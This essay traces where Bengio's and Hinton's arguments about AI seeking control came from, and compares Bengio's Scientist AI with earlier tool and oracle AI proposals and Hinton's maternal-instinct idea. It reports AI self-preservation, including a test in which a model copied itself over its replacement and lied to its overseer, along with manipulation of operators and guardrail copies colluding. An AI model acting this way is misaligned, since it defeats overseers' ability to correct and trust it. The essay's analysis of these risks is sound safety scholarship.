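The essay has eight numbered notes. Two cite the engineering papers by Konečný and colleagues (2016) and Dean and colleagues (2012). Another cites Bengio's paper with Anirudh Goyal on what brains could still teach machine learning. Bengio cites a 2023 preprint by Dan Hendrycks on the danger from competition, and a 2014 article by Roman Yampolskiy on *wireheading*, where a system tampers with its own reward. He cites *Human Compatible* where he remarks that alignment needs a breakthrough. He supports the suggestion that AI without agency might be safe with a 2017 preprint on AI "oracles" by Xavier O'Rorke and Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong had earlier co-written MIRI's report on corrigibility. An earlier copy of the essay on Bengio's site lists a ninth work, a book on group agency by Christian List and Philip Pettit.

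The remaining note cites Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), though not for instrumental convergence. It appears in a passage about watching every citizen second by second to prevent disasters, which Bengio thinks would destroy democracy and probably fail anyway. Outside the notes, he links to his own earlier post on safe AI and mentions the historian Yuval Noah Harari on manipulation through language. He gives the example of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue tasks by itself. For harmful subgoals, he credits only "the AI safety literature" and links to a page of further examples.

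Bengio returned to the subject in June 2023 with *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, in which he answered 22 sceptical questions, later adding one more. He comes closest to acknowledging where the argument came from in his answer about survival instincts. He writes there that self-preservation may emerge as "a convergent instrumental goal", "as discussed in the AI safety literature", and adds power, intelligence and knowledge as further goals of this kind. He uses Bostrom's terminology and nearly his list, but again names no author.

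He does name people elsewhere in the FAQ:

- On AI's present harms, he points to Ruha Benjamin's *Race after Technology*, Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI and his own work with the UN.
- On misaligned objectives, he uses Russell's examples of fossil fuel companies and endangered gorillas, DeepMind's collection of reward functions that went wrong, and a 1970 film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*.
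- On the advantages of digital computers, he sends readers to a particular minute of a talk by Hinton, and on AI and intimacy he mentions Harari again.
- On why people might be unable to unplug an AI, he summarises an overview by Oliver Sourbut, which had appeared on LessWrong.

He also links to his own posts and to a few works he describes without naming, including a recent paper that classifies catastrophic scenarios.

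Bengio credited Sourbut and Armstrong, so he evidently had no rule against citing people from the forums. The acknowledgements support this, since they list David Krueger as a commenter on the essay and Andrew Critch as a commenter on the FAQ. Krueger and Critch wrote ARCHES, the research agenda that took its definition of corrigibility from MIRI, where Critch had worked.

### The coffee robot

Bengio had summarised the argument for instrumental convergence in a Facebook discussion before 2023, so he can't have rediscovered it that year. The discussion followed a 2019 article by the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. A post on the Alignment Forum, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the text.

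LeCun and Zador had argued that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate. Russell answered with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a human might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human, the robot does best by pressing it. Suppose that coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a switch-off is 1%. Leaving the human alone is then worth 0.99 to the robot and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot will prefer the button even without hatred or a survival instinct.

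Zador objected that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate. If retaliation stops the robot 5% of the time, pressing the button is worth only 0.95, so the robot should not press it. He added that an all-powerful robot could simply put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he wanted to prevent that too. Zador had a good point about violence, but in his alternative the robot still defends its switch, which is the subgoal in dispute.

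LeCun's main objection was that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He compared doing so to building cars without brakes. Russell pointed to Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had once maximised clicks and then had to stop. LeCun saw this as proof that people can correct a bad objective. They disagreed mostly about whether designers would catch their mistakes in time.

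Bengio acted as moderator. He asked LeCun to respond to Russell, then restated Russell's view that dangerous behaviour could come from "imperfect value alignment and instrumental subgoals". He concluded that nobody could be sure of solving the alignment problem, but that it seemed reasonable to expect a solution eventually. So he knew the argument as Russell's, had heard serious objections to it, and was only moderately worried. Since Russell's group had cited Omohundro in 2016, the argument could plausibly have passed from "The Basic AI Drives" through Russell to Bengio's essay.

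### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio's accounts of his change of view fit this history. In a LessWrong comment correcting someone else's summary of his opinions, he said he had read "(a few)" AI safety papers for about a decade and had only recently begun writing on the subject. In the FAQ, he said he had cut his estimate of the time until superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 because of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

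Bengio gave a more personal account in an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He said he already knew some of the arguments from books and conversations, but didn't take them seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He kept studying after going public. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, about a year after the FAQ, he wrote that he had since learned a lot more about AI safety and had taken part in many debates, including several with LeCun.

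Bengio said he had changed his mind about how soon the danger might arrive and how much it mattered to him. He didn't claim to have found a new reason why machines would seek control.

His worry doesn't rest entirely on that reason either, as a formula in the FAQ makes clear. Bengio asks readers to estimate four probabilities:

- *A*: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
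- *B*: given *A*, someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: given *A*, someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance because it develops subgoals of its own.
- *D*: existing defences protect us even so.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*). With invented values of 0.5 for *A*, 0.4 for *B*, 0.5 for *C* and 0.6 for *D*, this gives 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.14. If a reader rejects instrumental convergence and every other route to misalignment, and so sets *C* to zero, the risk falls to 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is still more than half of the original figure.

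### Hinton's control subgoal

Hinton made his version of the argument at a conference in May 2023, two days after the *New York Times* reported that he had left Google. Brown's article *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* covers the talk. Hinton said that AI systems lack people's built-in motives, such as finding food and staying alive, but he expected that sooner or later someone would give them the ability to create their own subgoals. They would then quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". Six months later, he told Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He’s Built*, that control helps with "almost all goals" and that nobody knows how to stop AI from wanting it.

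Hinton's argument is instrumental convergence with Omohundro's several drives reduced to one. In these interviews he doesn't claim to have discovered the idea or say where it came from. "Subgoal" is an ordinary word in AI research, so his using it isn't evidence that he got the idea from the forums. The argument is also short enough that Hinton, who had spent fifty years thinking about learning machines, could have worked it out alone.

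Some of Hinton's other remarks also have early parallels. He told the conference that digital intelligences are immortal because people can run a lost system again on new hardware. Turing had said in 1951 that such machines would not die. Hinton also warned that an AI that had read every novel and all of Machiavelli could manipulate people into acting for it, even if it could not "directly pull levers". In 2002, Yudkowsky tested a similar idea by playing an AI locked in a box and trying to persuade another person over a text connection to let him out. He reported that he succeeded twice, but he kept the conversations secret. In his FAQ, Bengio also warns that an isolated AI could influence its operators and says that "lots of thought" has gone into isolation, but he doesn't mention Yudkowsky.

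Hinton had met at least one of the earlier writers, Bostrom. Raffi Khatchadourian's 2015 *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom describes them talking at a meeting in London. Hinton was already pessimistic about AI, mainly because he expected governments to abuse it, and he told Khatchadourian that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He could have learned about instrumental convergence from Bostrom at the meeting, but nothing in the profile shows that he did, so he may have rediscovered the idea independently.

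Like Bengio, Hinton attributes his change of mind to what AI systems can do. Brown reports that Hinton had long thought computer models less powerful than the brain, but changed his mind partly because many copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns, while a person who knows quantum mechanics has to explain it slowly to everyone else. According to Rothman, ChatGPT's ability to explain one of Hinton's jokes also astonished him. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Steven Bartlett asked Hinton how he could have failed to foresee the danger. Hinton answered that neural networks had been so primitive 20 or 30 years earlier that worrying about them seemed silly. He said he had recognised only "a few years ago" that the risk was real and might come quite soon.

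Hinton told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he wanted to warn about AI taking over because it was a risk people "didn't seem to understand very well". He was right if he meant the general public, but this explanation might have irritated people who had spent two decades on the subject.

### The missing complaint

Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, who long handled MIRI's communications, do not seem to have published any complaint that Bengio or Hinton took this argument without credit. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two scientists as allies. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions near the start that Bengio and Hinton signed the statement on extinction risk.

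Readers on LessWrong, where somebody posted the full text of Bengio's essay, responded warmly. One thought it uniquely useful that the essay came from an AI scientist rather than someone in AI safety, and praised it for avoiding jargon and in-group references. This reader may even have seen the missing names as an advantage, since a newcomer wouldn't feel that the essay belonged to a particular community. Another was pleased that Bengio had addressed the neglected point that knowing how to build a safe superintelligence wouldn't stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.

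One commenter criticized the essay for leaving out *inner misalignment*, the possibility that a system learns a goal in training other than the one its trainers reward. Another thought this was only one of the ways alignment could fail, and that adding more would have spoiled the essay as an introduction. By 2025, Bengio was warning in his talk that AI systems can pick up goals implicitly through training, which covers much of what the first commenter found missing.

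One commenter wrote that Krueger had talked to Bengio many times about alignment during his doctorate and deserved a lot of the credit for Bengio taking the risk seriously. Another recalled questioning Bengio about the danger at a 2014 conference in Montreal. Bengio jokingly asked whether the commenter was a journalist, then said that AI was still very far from such concerns.

Resentment over citations is hard to find in this case. Many forum readers wanted prominent scientists to repeat the argument, so they had little reason to object when Bengio and Hinton did.

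### Counting two experts as evidence

A missing citation can mislead readers even when nobody feels wronged by it. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, a forum post on how far to trust Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, recalls that critics used to dismiss AI safety because few machine learning experts endorsed it, and that Hinton's words persuaded a friend of the author's. People also defer to whoever had the idea first. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticizes such deference but lists two obvious reasons to give Yudkowsky's estimates weight, one of which is that he developed many of the initial arguments. Readers who count Yudkowsky, Bengio and Hinton as separate sources of evidence need to know who learned what from whom.

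Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that advanced AI will seek control, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that an expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement multiplies the odds by 3, making them 3 to 4, or about 43%. A second expert who reached the same view independently multiplies them by 3 again, to 9 to 4, or about 69%. If the second expert only repeats the first, he would have endorsed the claim whether or not it was true, so the reader should stay at 43%.

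Without a citation, the reader can't tell whether the second expert is repeating the first or endorsing the claim independently. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that an independent expert endorses true claims 60% of the time and false ones 20% of the time. The probability of a second endorsement is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the claim is true, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is false. The endorsement raises the odds by a factor of only 0.8/0.6, which brings the reader to 50%. This is lower than the midpoint between the two cases, 56%, because someone who repeats always agrees, so the endorsement makes repetition more likely.

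An expert who borrows an argument still adds evidence if he checks it before endorsing it. If he would accept a sound argument 80% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time, his endorsement doubles the odds that the argument is sound.

| What the second expert did | Factor applied to the odds | Reader's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Only repeated the first expert | 1 | 43% |
| Repeated or judged independently, with equal probability | 1.33 | 50% |
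| Borrowed the argument and checked it | 2 | 60% |
| Reached the view independently | 3 | 69% |

Bengio belongs in the row for checking because he took the argument from others, heard LeCun attack it at length and still thought it had force. Hinton is harder to place. His statements and Bengio's are not fully independent, because Hinton commented on a draft of Bengio's essay, Bengio refers readers to Hinton in his FAQ, and ChatGPT alarmed them both. But Hinton has clearly exercised some judgement of his own. In Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, he calls people who say AI will inevitably take over "crazy", along with those who say everything will be fine. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thinks catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

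LeCun's opinion has to count too. If he is three times as likely to reject the claim when it is false as when it is true, his rejection cancels one independent endorsement and lowers the reader's confidence in the claim from 69% back to 43%.

Experiments can provide evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. In his 2025 talk, Bengio described a test by Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI systems for deception. A model found files saying that a new version was about to replace it, copied itself over the new version, and then pretended to the person in charge that it didn't know what had happened. Bengio said that recent results like this had turned a theoretical concern into an experimental one. The results support the claim that AI systems sometimes protect themselves more strongly than they support Omohundro's explanation of why. Bengio thought it plausible that some of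 the behaviour comes from training on human writing, in which people usually want to stay alive.

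## Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI and the older debate about tool AI

Bengio also proposed a way to avoid building machines that seek control. In *AI Scientists*, which he posted on his website on 7 May 2023, about two weeks before the essay on rogue AI, he suggested that a system could be immensely useful by explaining the world and answering questions, without ever acting. LessWrong readers recognised this as *tool AI*, an idea they had argued about since 2012, and several thought Bengio had overlooked its known flaws.

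### A scientist that never acts

Bengio modelled the system on an idealised scientist who keeps in mind every theory that fits the evidence. The mathematical version of this is *Bayesian inference*. The system gives each theory a probability, which is higher if the theory is simple and explains the observations well. To answer a question, it averages the theories' answers, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that a virus causes some disease and 30% that a toxin does. If a drug would work 60% of the time against the virus and 10% against the toxin, the system puts the drug's chance of working at 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%.

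No computer can list every theory, so Bengio wanted to train large neural networks to generate likely theories one at a time and to estimate the averaged answers. He wrote that these networks are guaranteed to approach the correct Bayesian answers as they grow larger and train longer. The system would be trained only for truth, without goals or any need to act in the world.

People would choose the questions, decide which of the suggested experiments to run and take moral responsibility for what followed. Bengio conceded that his AI scientists couldn't wash the dishes, but thought they could help find new therapies or materials that capture carbon dioxide. He argued that nobody has to solve the alignment problem for an AI that never acts. He suggested that governments ban powerful autonomous systems, which he called "executives", unless somebody proves them safe. He accepted that enforcing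 such a ban would take more international cooperation than the world is used to.

The essay's four numbered notes all cite technical papers on machine learning. It cites no forum posts, MIRI reports or work on tool AI, but it strongly recommends Russell's *Human Compatible*, which warns that a question-answering machine whose objective is to answer accurately has reason to acquire more computing power and to make people ask it easier questions. Bengio's Scientist AI is supposed to have no such objective, but he didn't discuss the warning.

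### Karnofsky's tool and its critics

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term "tool AI" in May 2012, according to LessWrong's *Tool AI*. He was criticising MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent calculates which action would best achieve an aim and then carries it out, whereas a tool makes the same calculation but only shows the user the result, its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky agreed that a superintelligent agent would be dangerous, but he thought nobody needed to build one. He added that people wouldn't have to confine a tool, because it would have no motives. His post drew 1,277 comments.

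Yudkowsky replied a month later. He listed ways in which a tool would be about as hard to specify and make safe as an agent, and pointed out that few leading thinkers on general AI were proposing tool AI.

Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, all then at Oxford, published "Thinking Inside the Box" in the journal *Minds and Machines* the same year. They studied *oracle AI*, a system that does nothing except answer questions. Unlike Karnofsky's tool, an oracle may have goals of its own, so they considered how to isolate it physically and how to shape its motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

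Over the next few years, writers on and around the forums developed four main objections to tools and oracles.

Answers can steer people, so a system with any goal for the world outside itself has reason to choose answers for their effects on readers. Even a system whose only goal is accuracy may have a choice to make. Suppose people ask it whether a bank will fail this month. If it announces a 5% chance, customers stay calm and the chance is 5%. If it announces 90%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so the goal of accuracy doesn't determine which one the system gives.

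A plan can be dangerous to follow even if the system that produced it has no goals. Yudkowsky argued that a plan clever enough to be worth asking for has far too many consequences to list, so the tool must pick out the ones the user would want to know about. Doing that well requires knowing what people care about, which is a large part of the alignment problem. John Wentworth illustrated the danger on LessWrong in 2020 with a story in which somebody asks a language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator and gets a design that works, but never thinks to ask whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb.

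The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" that agents may outcompete tools. A tool that recommends share trades has to wait for a person to approve each one, while an agent can trade without waiting. Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent, because the methods that teach a system to act can also teach it which data to study, how long to think and when to look something up. Karnofsky had already heard a simpler version of the argument in 2012, that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that this would be a different problem from the one MIRI was working on.

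A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. A person can ask it how to achieve a goal, follow its advice, report the result and ask again, and a short program can replace that person. Auto-GPT, which appeared a few weeks before Bengio's essay, did this with an ordinary language model.

### How LessWrong received the essay

According to the dates on LessWrong, Roman Leventov posted an annotated reply to Bengio's essay on the evening of 8 May 2023, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, posted the full essay less than three hours later. Habryka thought it very similar in structure to earlier tool AI proposals and recommended Gwern's essay as the best response to such proposals.

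Leventov also saw the resemblance to tool and oracle AI, but he worried mainly that Bengio's plan would give scientists and governments far more powerful technology without making them any wiser about using it. He thought AI would eventually have to help with ethics as well as science, and that if it became good at both, there would be little reason to deny it agency. One reader replied that misuse and a machine going wrong by itself are separate problems, and that solving the second would be worthwhile.

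Most of the comments under Habryka's post were friendly. One commenter thought Bengio held roughly the position Karnofsky had held ten years earlier, and hoped that similar arguments would show him his mistakes. Another asked whether the system was supposed to be safe because it couldn't act or because it wouldn't want to do harm. The essay doesn't clearly separate the two. They call for different precautions because the safety of a system that can't act depends on the barriers around it, and a system that wants nothing may not need any.

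Other commenters repeated the old objections with new examples. One thought a program like Auto-GPT might be enough to turn Bengio's scientist into an agent. Another warned that a fairly weak rogue agent could do great damage if it could consult a scientist AI. In the proposal's favour, a third suggested that tools only had to stay tools until people had used them to solve alignment for agents. None of these commenters complained that Bengio had failed to credit Karnofsky.

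Bengio defended the basic idea in a LessWrong comment. He described a pure scientist that only reasons about the observations it already has and doesn't run experiments to gain knowledge. In his view, it is agency and rewards that "induce a preference over certain states of the world", and his scientist would have neither. This responds to the worry about manipulation, but an AI with no preferences could still design Wentworth's fusion generator.

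### The answers in the 2025 paper

Bengio engaged with the older debate much more fully in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a long paper he wrote with Cohen and eleven others. They concede that an AI that just answers queries "is not a new idea", and call their version *Scientist AI*. As in the 2023 essay, one part generates theories and another answers questions by averaging over them.

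Bengio and colleagues want to train Scientist AI differently from a chatbot. A language model learns to continue human writing, and may pick up people's motives and falsehoods along with their knowledge. Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and work out separately whether it is true. Suppose the system gives a drug a 50% chance of being safe, and then the manufacturer announces that it is safe. If manufacturers make this announcement for 90% of safe drugs and 60% of unsafe ones, the probability rises only to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%. Bengio and colleagues connect this to *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report what it believes, which Paul Christiano and two colleagues described in a report announced on the Alignment Forum in 2021.

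The section on keeping the system from becoming an agent cites six works. Three are about oracles: the 2012 article by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and the 2017 preprint by Armstrong and O'Rorke. Two are by writers well known on the forums: one from 2016 by Christiano and one from 2023 by Evan Hubinger and several colleagues. The last is a machine learning paper about forecasts that change what they predict. None of the six is a MIRI report, and the section doesn't mention Karnofsky, Yudkowsky or Gwern. Still, Bengio's 2023 essay had cited none of the six.

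| Objection | Answer in the 2023 essay | Answer in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Answers can steer people | Training aims only at truth | Training uses fixed data, and people ask about worlds where the answer has no effect |
| A plan can be dangerous to follow | People decide whether to act | Scientist AI estimates the risk of harm and blocks dangerous actions |
| Agents outcompete tools | Governments ban unsafe agents | Scientist AI designs experiments without being an agent, and can supervise agents |
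| A tool is easy to turn into an agent | Governments ban unsafe agents | Technical guardrails, security and regulation |

The paper discusses steering in the most detail. A system trained by reinforcement learning can raise its reward by changing the world. Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI could improve its score only by changing its own parameters, because its data stay the same whatever it answers. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next.

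People could address self-fulfilling forecasts by asking what would happen if the answer had no influence. In the bank example, they would ask how likely the bank is to fail if nobody ever reads the forecast, and that question has only one right answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke described a closely related design in 2017, in which the oracle gets a reward only when nobody sees its answer. But a forecast made on the assumption that nobody will read it may be wrong once people do, so Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system check whether releasing the answer would cause harm.

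Bengio and his coauthors want the system to reject questions that have no single right answer. A conditional probability, for example, is one probability divided by another, so a question that assumes something impossible requires dividing zero by zero. Any answer then counts as correct, and a hidden agent could choose its answer to influence people.

They also consider whether an agent could hide inside one of the system's theories, a worry for which they cite Christiano. They answer that a theory with a hidden agenda needs a longer description, and that Bayesian inference penalises length. Ten extra bits make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable to begin with. But this assumes that the agent is an addition to an otherwise honest theory. Christiano had suggested that a fairly short theory might itself produce agents, which could then manipulate the predictions. The researchers say that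 this threat needs more study.

They propose using Scientist AI as a *guardrail* that checks the plans of another system (or another copy of itself) for danger. The guardrail lists the plausible ways to read a safety rule, estimates the chance that the proposed action breaks at least one of them, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. It should therefore block an action that is fine on three readings of "do no harm" but disastrous on a fourth. This goes well beyond the 2023 essay, which relied on people to notice the danger. Yudkowsky's difficulty remains, since the guardrail still has to identify what people would count as harm, but it no longer has to settle on one definition.

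Bengio and colleagues partly answer Gwern's argument by describing how a network could learn to suggest experiments that are likely to reveal which theory is right. The network would choose which data to get next, a task Gwern expected only agents to do well, but people would run the experiments. Relying on people may be fast enough for biology, where an experiment can take weeks anyway, but it doesn't help with tasks like trading, where the whole disadvantage is having to wait for a person.

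They largely concede that a tool is easy to turn into an agent. They describe how someone could do it by repeatedly asking the system what to do next and feeding it the results. They hope to prevent this with technical guardrails, security and law, an approach close to Bengio's position in 2023.

### Objections that critics think remain

When the paper's summary appeared on the forums as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one critic liked its direction but thought it drew too sharp a line between agents and other systems. A program that grades chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess-playing agent, without any internal change, if somebody plays the move it grades highest.

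This critic acknowledged that the paper discusses objections to oracles but found its answers incomplete. The critic argued that the second copy does not protect anyone if the two copies collude. (Eric Drexler had argued on LessWrong in 2022 that developers can make collusion difficult by using AI systems that differ from one another. Copies of one system do not differ.) A powerful enough system will probably form hypotheses about itself, even if no question mentions it. The system also keeps some freedom even if each question has a unique answer, because several complete models of the world may fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers. The critic thought the safeguards would help with moderately capable systems and fail with superhuman ones.

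A defender of the approach, who said the paper's arguments were Bengio's and offered a separate case, described a spectrum of how likely different kinds of training are to produce an agent. At one end, a system trained to raise a company's share price by taking many actions a second for years would almost certainly be a powerful agent. Today's language models, which learn partly from rewards for finishing tasks, are far from that end. At the other end is a system trained only on its answers, never on their effects. It could still turn out to be an agent, but that seems much less likely. The critic agreed about the spectrum, and the dispute narrowed to how often an agent would emerge by accident. The critic argued that a system trained to predict agents has to learn how agents achieve their goals, and might apply that knowledge to itself.

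Another commenter suggested that if the less agentic training method needs far more computing power to reach the same ability, such as curing cancer, the extra computation might bring back some of the agency the method was supposed to avoid. Nobody in the discussion knew how to estimate the net effect.

Someone else claimed that if people act on the system's advice, the system and the people together form an agent. The defender replied that an agent picks its outputs to bring about some result and will change them if people plan to respond differently, while an oracle gives the true answer however people plan to respond. This reply works well for questions such as "Will this code make the robot walk?" It works less well for another commenter's example, in which someone asks the oracle to write the code and installs whatever comes back. Many different programs would make the robot walk, so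 the oracle must use something besides truth to choose one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when they write that the risks of instrumental goals could return if people ask for plans.

A more hostile critic, in *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, complained directly that Bengio had revived an old idea. The critic had seen Yudkowsky's posts "from over ten years ago" on why tool AI doesn't solve alignment, and felt sure that others in AI safety had already told Bengio what was wrong with his plan. The critic's main example was that the system, if asked how to cure cancer, might reply with steps that include building an agent to find the cure. The proposed guardrail is meant to catch this kind of answer, and the critic didn't explain why it would fail.

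The same critic argued that a system can't learn what causes what unless it acts, but a system can also learn from experiments that people run. Suppose people who drink more coffee sleep worse. Either coffee keeps them awake or bad sleepers drink coffee to get through the day, and more data of the same kind won't show which. Now suppose researchers give coffee to randomly chosen people, of whom 80% should sleep badly if coffee is the cause and 50% if it isn't. If the first five all sleep badly, a system that began at even odds will put the odds that coffee is the cause at (0.8/0.5)⁵, or about 10 to 1. Scientist AI could learn from experiments like this, including ones it had suggested. The critic was more convincing in saying that laboratories whose AI can explore for itself will probably move faster, which was Gwern's point.

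### LawZero and the return of the agent

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea. A year later, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) presented a formal argument for the system's central part, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call it "disinterested" because it has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

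Their main requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that nothing in the training may favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what happens after people use it. This rules out the usual practice of rewarding a model when users like its answers. The data must also separate claims from facts. Most text enters as a record that a particular source said something on a particular date, and only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proofs enter as facts.

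A guardrail screens the Predictor's answers by comparing the risk of answering with the risk of not answering. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 1 in 10,000 if the system doesn't answer and 1 in 1,000 if it does. Answering multiplies the odds by about ten, and the natural logarithm of ten is 2.3. If the designers have set the limit on this logarithm at 1, which lets the odds grow by a factor of about 2.7, the system withholds its answer.

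The Predictor also estimates these risks, so it would be dangerous if it consistently underestimated them. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is very unlikely to produce such a Predictor, because a catastrophe would require many coordinated errors. Suppose that 20 warnings all have to fail, and that a randomly chosen Predictor misses each one with probability 1 in 10. If the errors are independent, all 20 fail with probability 10⁻²⁰. But if one flaw can cause all the errors, and one Predictor in 1,000 has it, the probability is at least 1 in 1,000. The researchers' argument therefore depends on training having no tendency to produce such flaws. They prove a bound under stated assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous Predictors are, and they find those assumptions plausible because of consequence-invariance.

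They clearly state the argument's limits. It doesn't cover misuse, or harm from errors the Predictor makes because it lacks data or computing power. Wentworth's fusion generator could be an example of either. They also give no finished algorithm for separating claims from facts, only the conditions such an algorithm must meet.

Bengio and his co-authors distinguish their work from earlier research on oracles, which in their account tried to contain a superintelligence that already existed. They would instead train the AI "within the box", so that it probably never develops preferences. Their account describes the research on containment well, but it is less fair to Armstrong and O'Rorke, whose design changed the oracle's incentives. Karnofsky had made much the same distinction in 2012, when he said that a tool would not need to be contained because it would have no motives.

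The ban on agency has become less strict. In April 2025, Bengio was already presenting non-agentic AI as the start of a possible path to safe agents. In the 2026 design, ordinary program code can query the Predictor and take actions, as long as the Predictor doesn't rate them too risky. The September paper *AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The paper places Scientist AI inside a wider set of independent checks and operational controls, because a good forecast of risk isn't enough to make a whole system safe.

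In a 2026 interview, the podcast host Rob Wiblin told Bengio he had understood the system to be unable to act and as indifferent to the world as a weather model is to the weather. He asked whether the idea was more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, and Bengio said yes. According to the summary of the episode, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, Bengio now believes that the honest predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and that it need not cost more to build than current systems. The summary also mentions critics who doubt the method would be so sound in practice or think it will arrive too late to matter.

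### Reinvention and extension

In his 2023 essay, Bengio reinvented tool AI, or at least revived it without saying so. As in Karnofsky's post, the machine informs and people act, and Bengio expects this to be safe for the same reason. He could well have reached the idea independently, since he came to it through his own research on Bayesian methods and used none of the forum's vocabulary. Two weeks later, in the rogue AI essay, he cited Armstrong and O'Rorke on oracles. He may have found their preprint in the meantime, perhaps because of the forum replies, or he may have known of it already.

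The training method goes beyond the earlier proposals. Karnofsky pointed to Google Maps as an example but didn't explain how to build a general intelligence that works like it, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom mostly asked how to control an oracle that already existed. Bengio and his colleagues have proposed how to train one, stated the conditions it must meet and tried to prove that it would be safe. Parts of the design have precedents, including the questions about worlds where nobody reads the answer, and the 2025 paper names several of these precedents.

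A charge of withheld credit is therefore weak after 2023, although Karnofsky has received less credit than the Oxford researchers. The 2025 section on agency cites their journal article rather than his argument, which appeared only on a forum. He doesn't seem to have complained.

The charge that Bengio revived a proposal without addressing the known objections to it is stronger. It is a fair criticism of the 2023 essay, which left people to judge whether plans were dangerous and relied on a ban to deal with competition from agents. The 2025 paper addressed the objections about steering and dangerous plans in detail, though critics doubt that its answers would hold for a superhuman system. Gwern's objection has held up best, because Bengio has responded to it by designing an agent.

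## Geoffrey Hinton's maternal instincts and earlier proposals for AI that cares about people

Bengio hoped to build an AI without goals so that it would not seek control. Hinton expects companies to build agents with goals regardless of advice, so he wants those agents to care about people as a mother cares about her baby. In 2001, Bill Hibbard, who later compared Russell's book with his own work, had already suggested a mother's love as a model for AI. Yudkowsky used Hibbard's article as an example of how to destroy the world by mistake, and the two argued about it in public.

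### An AI that nobody can fire

Hinton presented his idea of giving AI maternal instincts at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that Hinton began with his expectation that any smart AI will develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. He thought trying to keep such a system submissive was hopeless because it would be much cleverer than its keepers. According to a Greek account of the talk, Madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*, he predicted that AI might manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets.

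The only case Hinton could think of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was "a mother being controlled by her baby". He therefore wanted AI systems to have maternal instincts. He admitted it wasn't clear how to build them in, but said researchers should work on it. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, he also saw a chance for real international cooperation, since every country wants AI to support its people rather than replace them.

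Hinton has repeated and extended the proposal this year. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) quotes him explaining that people need AI mothers and not AI assistants, because "you can't fire your mother". If nobody can fire an AI, nobody can correct it either, so Hinton is making a large concession by giving up on corrigibility and relying on the AI's goals being right.

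BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* describes a talk in Toronto in the spring, where Hinton said that AI systems should care more about people than about themselves. According to one of his slides, they should want humans "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". He said these AI mothers should also protect people from rogue AIs. He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

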